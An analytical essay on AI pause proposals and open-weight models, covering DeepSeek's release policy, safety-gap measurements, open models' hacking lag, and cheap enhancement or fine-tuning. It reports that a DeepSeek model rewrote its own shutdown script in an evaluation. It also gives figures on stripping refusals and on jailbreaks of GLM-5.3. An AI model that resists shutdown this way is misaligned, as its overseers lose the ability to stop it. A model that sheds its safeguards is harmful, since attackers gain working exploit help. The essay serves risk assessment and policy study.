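The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading models available only through their developers' services. A model that is behind overall can still lead in one of these areas.

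| Level | The model's ability in a risk area | Condition for releasing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | Analysis against "red lines", safety measures, testing without guardrails, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Analysis showing a recorded safety margin below the red lines, and committee approval |

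The Chinese journalist 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, adds that at L2 DeepSeek must prioritize safety measures that still work after release and consider releasing the model in phases. If the company judges the remaining risk unacceptable, it will not release the model.

Testing without guardrails means switching off the filters on DeepSeek's servers. About a week before the policy appeared, Concordia AI published an evaluation in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script. ChinaTechNews reports that the model did this 12% of the time with the company's filters on and 40% of the time without them.

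However, press accounts of the policy don't mention any test in which DeepSeek fine-tunes the model as an attacker would. OpenAI ran such a test on gpt-oss before release, fine-tuning it for harmful abilities.

The levels also depend on what rivals release. A model weaker than one already available probably gives an attacker little that is new, so a DeepSeek model at L2 can fall to L1 when a competitor publishes something stronger, even though it has become no safer. The levels therefore limit how much danger DeepSeek adds, but the total danger can keep rising. Only the red lines don't depend on competitors' models, and DeepSeek applies them by expert judgement, without fixed numerical limits.

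Outsiders would find it hard to check how strictly DeepSeek follows the policy. The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from the company's own management, safety, legal, product and other teams, and it can invite outside experts. The company would record the safety margin for an L3 model internally and has not promised to publish the full analysis. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts whether AI companies will keep such commitments when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

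The policy's status is also uncertain. On December 4, the day after the policy appeared, 观察者网 found that DeepSeek had removed it from its website, so the outlet had to rely on copies that users had saved. The outlet reported no explanation for the removal.

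## Can released models become dangerous without a new frontier run?

A pause would leave people free to download, alter and run models already public. Such a model could turn out to be more dangerous than it looked on release for three reasons. Its refusals may have hidden a dangerous ability. People may find better ways of using it, such as giving it tools or more time to work on a problem. Or someone may train it further and give it a new ability.

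### Uncovering what a model already knows

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how much danger the removal of refusals exposes in models of different sizes. The team, from the research organisation FAR.AI, used Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with between half a billion and 405 billion weights, and tested each model in two ways. They counted how often it complied with open-ended requests for help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks, about 1,100 in all. They also gave it WMDP, the multiple-choice test whose biology part O'Brien and colleagues used on their filtered models. Then they multiplied the two results:

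effective dangerous capability = share of requests answered × share of test questions answered correctly.

The safety gap is how much this number rises when someone removes a model's safeguards. The gap widened as the models got bigger, and a hypothetical example shows why. Suppose removing refusals raises compliance from 10% to 90% in two models, a small one that gets 40% of the test right and a large one that gets 80%. The number rises from 0.04 to 0.36 for the small model and from 0.08 to 0.72 for the large one. The large model's gap is twice as wide because it gets twice as much of the test right.

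The product is a crude measure. A model that complied with every request and guessed on a four-option test would score 0.25 without any relevant knowledge, and picking the right option doesn't show that a model could guide someone through laboratory work. Dombrowski and colleagues would have preferred to grade answers to realistic dangerous requests against experts' answers, but they knew of no such test and thought that publishing one could be a security risk.

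Removing a model's safeguards takes very little computation. Volkov did it in 45 minutes on one A100, an older Nvidia chip that performs at most about 3 × 10^14 operations a second. That is at most 8 × 10^17 FLOP, about 12,000 times less than the level at which MIRI's draft would require approval. But removing safeguards cannot give a model abilities it didn't have when its developer published it.

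Removing a model's safeguards may reveal little additional hacking ability. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that the model, which Z.ai released in June 2026, refused most openly malicious requests. But it refused none of ten tasks that asked it to develop a software exploit as an agent, using tools over many steps.

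Biology is harder to judge. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, but CAISI graded the answers only for compliance and detail, so they may have been wrong.

### How capable are the models already public?

A pause would leave released open models in circulation, and the danger they pose depends on how capable they are when it starts. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, estimates how far open models trail closed ones at hacking. On 70 short hacking tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier.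 Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

The simulated networks had no active defenders, so real ones would be harder to break into. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

CAISI likewise put GLM-5.2 four months behind on hacking and about six months behind overall. The gap varied a lot by subject. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science exam, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 92.9%. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working exploit, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. Epoch AI, a research group, found in May that the best open models had trailed in general ability by an average of four months since January.

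AISI warned that its estimate didn't predict whether open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview had shown in April. Z.ai released its next model, GLM-5.3, in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that it could build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but Epoch AI's results point the same way. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier. In a controlled experiment, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, used about $1,000 of computing to have GLM-5.3 build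 an attack that compromised six recent releases of the Firefox browser.

How much harm follows is less clear. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits an earlier argument that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had leaked in April, because little seemed to change in the month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3. A flood of serious vulnerability disclosures followed in October. Lambert still largely holds the view but is now nervous about it. An exploit is only one step in an attack (someone also has to get the victim to visit the malicious site), and defenders use these models too.

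These lags are a better guide to how capable open models would be at the start of a pause than to how much they would improve afterward. Open models have kept up because their developers kept training new ones, and a pause that bound Z.ai and DeepSeek as well as Anthropic and OpenAI would stop the largest of those training runs. If such a pause began now, the public would keep models roughly as good at hacking as the closed models of spring 2026. Those models would become more dangerous only if people learned to use them better or trained them further.

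### Getting more from the same weights

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveyed ways of improving a finished model. These include teaching it to use tools such as a web browser, wording requests differently, organising several copies of the model into a team, picking the best of many attempts and fine-tuning the model on better data.

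An improvement on a maths exam is hard to compare with one on a reading test, so they converted each into a compute-equivalent gain:

CEG = C′ / C.

Here C is the computation used to train the model, and C′ is the computation it would have taken to train a model without the enhancement to do equally well on the same test. For example, Toolformer's developers fine-tuned it, a model with 6.7 billion weights, to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, maths and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so the tools produced a gain of more than 20 on those tests.

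Most of the enhancements in the survey had a gain above five, and fine-tuning for them typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Some enhancements also made the model more expensive to run.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing the web to answer questions | Over 13 on one test | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
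| Reasoning step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times higher |
| Rating 100 attempts and keeping the best | Over 26 on one maths test | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| Learning from a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% | Unchanged |
| Learning to follow instructions | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language tests | About 0.3% | Unchanged |

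These gains can't simply be multiplied. A tool with a gain of 20 and a prompting method with a gain of 9 don't make the model 180 times better, because each gain applies to the test on which it was measured. A calculator, for example, doesn't help with history questions. The last row of the table is the extreme case, with an enormous gain on one skill and none on many others. Even on a single test, two enhancements may fix the same mistakes. A model that works through a sum step by step may get it right without the calculator, in which case the calculator adds nothing.

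Researchers have combined enhancements with good results, but Davidson and colleagues say the total gain from combining them is unknown. They ran no experiments and had little confidence in any single figure, though more in the general pattern. Their survey is also three years old, and developers now build several of these enhancements into their models before release. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, for example, already reason step by step, so an attacker can't get that gain again.

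Still, even a modest gain matters under the proposed thresholds. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. If an enhancement improved its performance on some task as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, it would do that task as well as a model trained with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. That is 25 times MIRI's ceiling and more than the 10^25 FLOP at which the Sanders bill would pause training.

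A better prompt, or a program that coordinates copies of the model, can enhance a model without any training, so a limit on training wouldn't prevent this. The extra running cost isn't much of an obstacle either. AISI estimated that one long run of GLM-5.2 on its simulated network cost $46. Scher and colleagues agree that once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments would have to control the use of models as well as their training. Their draft leaves out controls on use because they would be more invasive, and the prospect of needing them is one of the main reasons they want to halt early.

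### Adding abilities by further training

An attacker with more money and skill could train a model in the dangerous subject itself. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how the company tried this on gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025. The researchers wanted the most capable version they could make, which is much harder to make than one that merely complies with harmful requests. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web. For hacking, they had it practise writing and running code to solve capture-the-flag challenges, which are security puzzles with a hidden answer.

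The altered model still did worse in both subjects than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level on its risk scale that calls for stronger precautions. gpt-oss might add slightly to the biology capabilities already available from open models, but OpenAI judged that it did not go far beyond the best of them overall. These findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

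This is better evidence than a count of refusals, because experts did the training and had the methods of a strong model developer. Few attackers would do as well. But it covers only gpt-oss. An attacker today could start from GLM-5.3. CAISI rated its predecessor about level with GPT-5.2, a much later model than o3. Researchers would have to repeat the study on each new model to learn what further training could make it capable of.

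Moonshot's work on Kimi K3 suggests that a released model can become much better at hacking without a new frontier run. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that British and American government testers gave K3 a score of 32.2% for hacking in July, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. On Moonshot's own hacking test, K3 scored 33% and K3.1 Pro scored 81% three months later, even after the company's filtering. If Maier is right that the two models share a base, post-training accounts for nearly all of the difference.

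Would MIRI's cap on post-training have prevented this? Moonshot does not appear to have published how many operations K3.1 Pro's extra reinforcement learning took. A rough calculation gives some idea of what the cap of 10^23 FLOP allows. Take a model that uses 50 billion of its weights for each token. Writing a token takes about two operations per weight and learning from it takes about six more, or 4 × 10^11 in all. The cap would then cover

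10^23 / (4 × 10^11) = 2.5 × 10^11 tokens,

which is about 12 million practice attempts of 20,000 tokens each. That is a great deal of practice for one narrow skill, though spread over hundreds of kinds of task, as Moonshot's training was, it would go less far.

Smaller jobs fall in the range that the draft permits with approval. One per cent of gpt-oss-120B's training compute, the upper end of what Davidson and colleagues give as typical, is 5 × 10^22 FLOP. Sixteen H100s would take about 72 days to do that much training at the speed assumed in the table of MIRI's thresholds, or about 36 days with lower-precision arithmetic. At $3 an hour for each chip, that would cost between $40,000 and $80,000. A criminal group could pay that and would not ask for approval. It would also need suitable training tasks and people who can run reinforcement learning well, which are probably harder to get than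 the chips.

### Can a pause tolerate public models?

Some supporters of open weights suspect that campaigners for a pause also want to ban open models. Astral Codex Ten calls this a reasonable inference, since nobody can control such models centrally. But *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026), a LessWrong forum post, argues for stopping frontier development while leaving open models alone. Its author discloses at the start that he or she works for a company that serves open-weight models.

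The argument is about superintelligence, particularly recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors that do the same in turn. According to danielms, today's open models aren't intelligent enough to do this and can't work for long enough. Smaller companies couldn't use them for it either, because AI research needs huge amounts of computation as well as ideas. danielms also says that the models leading companies use internally are far ahead of open ones, and the gap is probably widening. This doesn't contradict AISI's findings, because AISI compared open models only with closed models that companies had announced, and only on hacking.

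The main difficulty for this view is that training a model to a given level of ability takes less and less computation. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the amount needed has fallen by a factor of three each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) gives a newer estimate of about six. The table applies both rates to gpt-oss-120B, starting from its release in August 2025.

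| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until 10^24 FLOP is enough to match it | Time until 10^22 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.5 years | 5.7 years |
| 6 times | 11 months | 3.5 years |

At the faster rate, a developer could already train a model as good as gpt-oss-120B from scratch within MIRI's ceiling, and by early 2029 could do so without needing approval. Developers could later do the same with stronger models. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

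The best reply is that researchers have to find these gains, often through large experiments, so a pause that stopped the experiments would slow the gains as well. MIRI's draft restricts research for this reason. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research, few enough for governments to keep track of through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs used only methods from a permitted list.

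But one good idea could upset this. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of progress at the slower rate. Scher and colleagues worry especially about a discovery that makes much better use of fine-tuning, or of computation while a model is running. Public weights would make such a discovery more dangerous, because everyone who had kept a copy of a strong model could apply the new method to it at once, with no large training run for inspectors to notice. Some of the necessary experiments would fit on 16 chips. A ban on publishing might slow the spread of such a method, but nobody can recall a method once it is out, just as nobody can recall released weights.

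So the case for tolerating public models depends on limits on research that nobody has yet tried to enforce. It also depends on the claim that open models can't carry out AI research on their own. That claim is about the models of November 2026, and open models have been catching up with closed ones within several months. If closed models learn to do that research and the pause begins only after an open model has caught up, the research could continue without the human experts whom the draft proposes to watch, on any large enough collection of chips that inspectors had missed.
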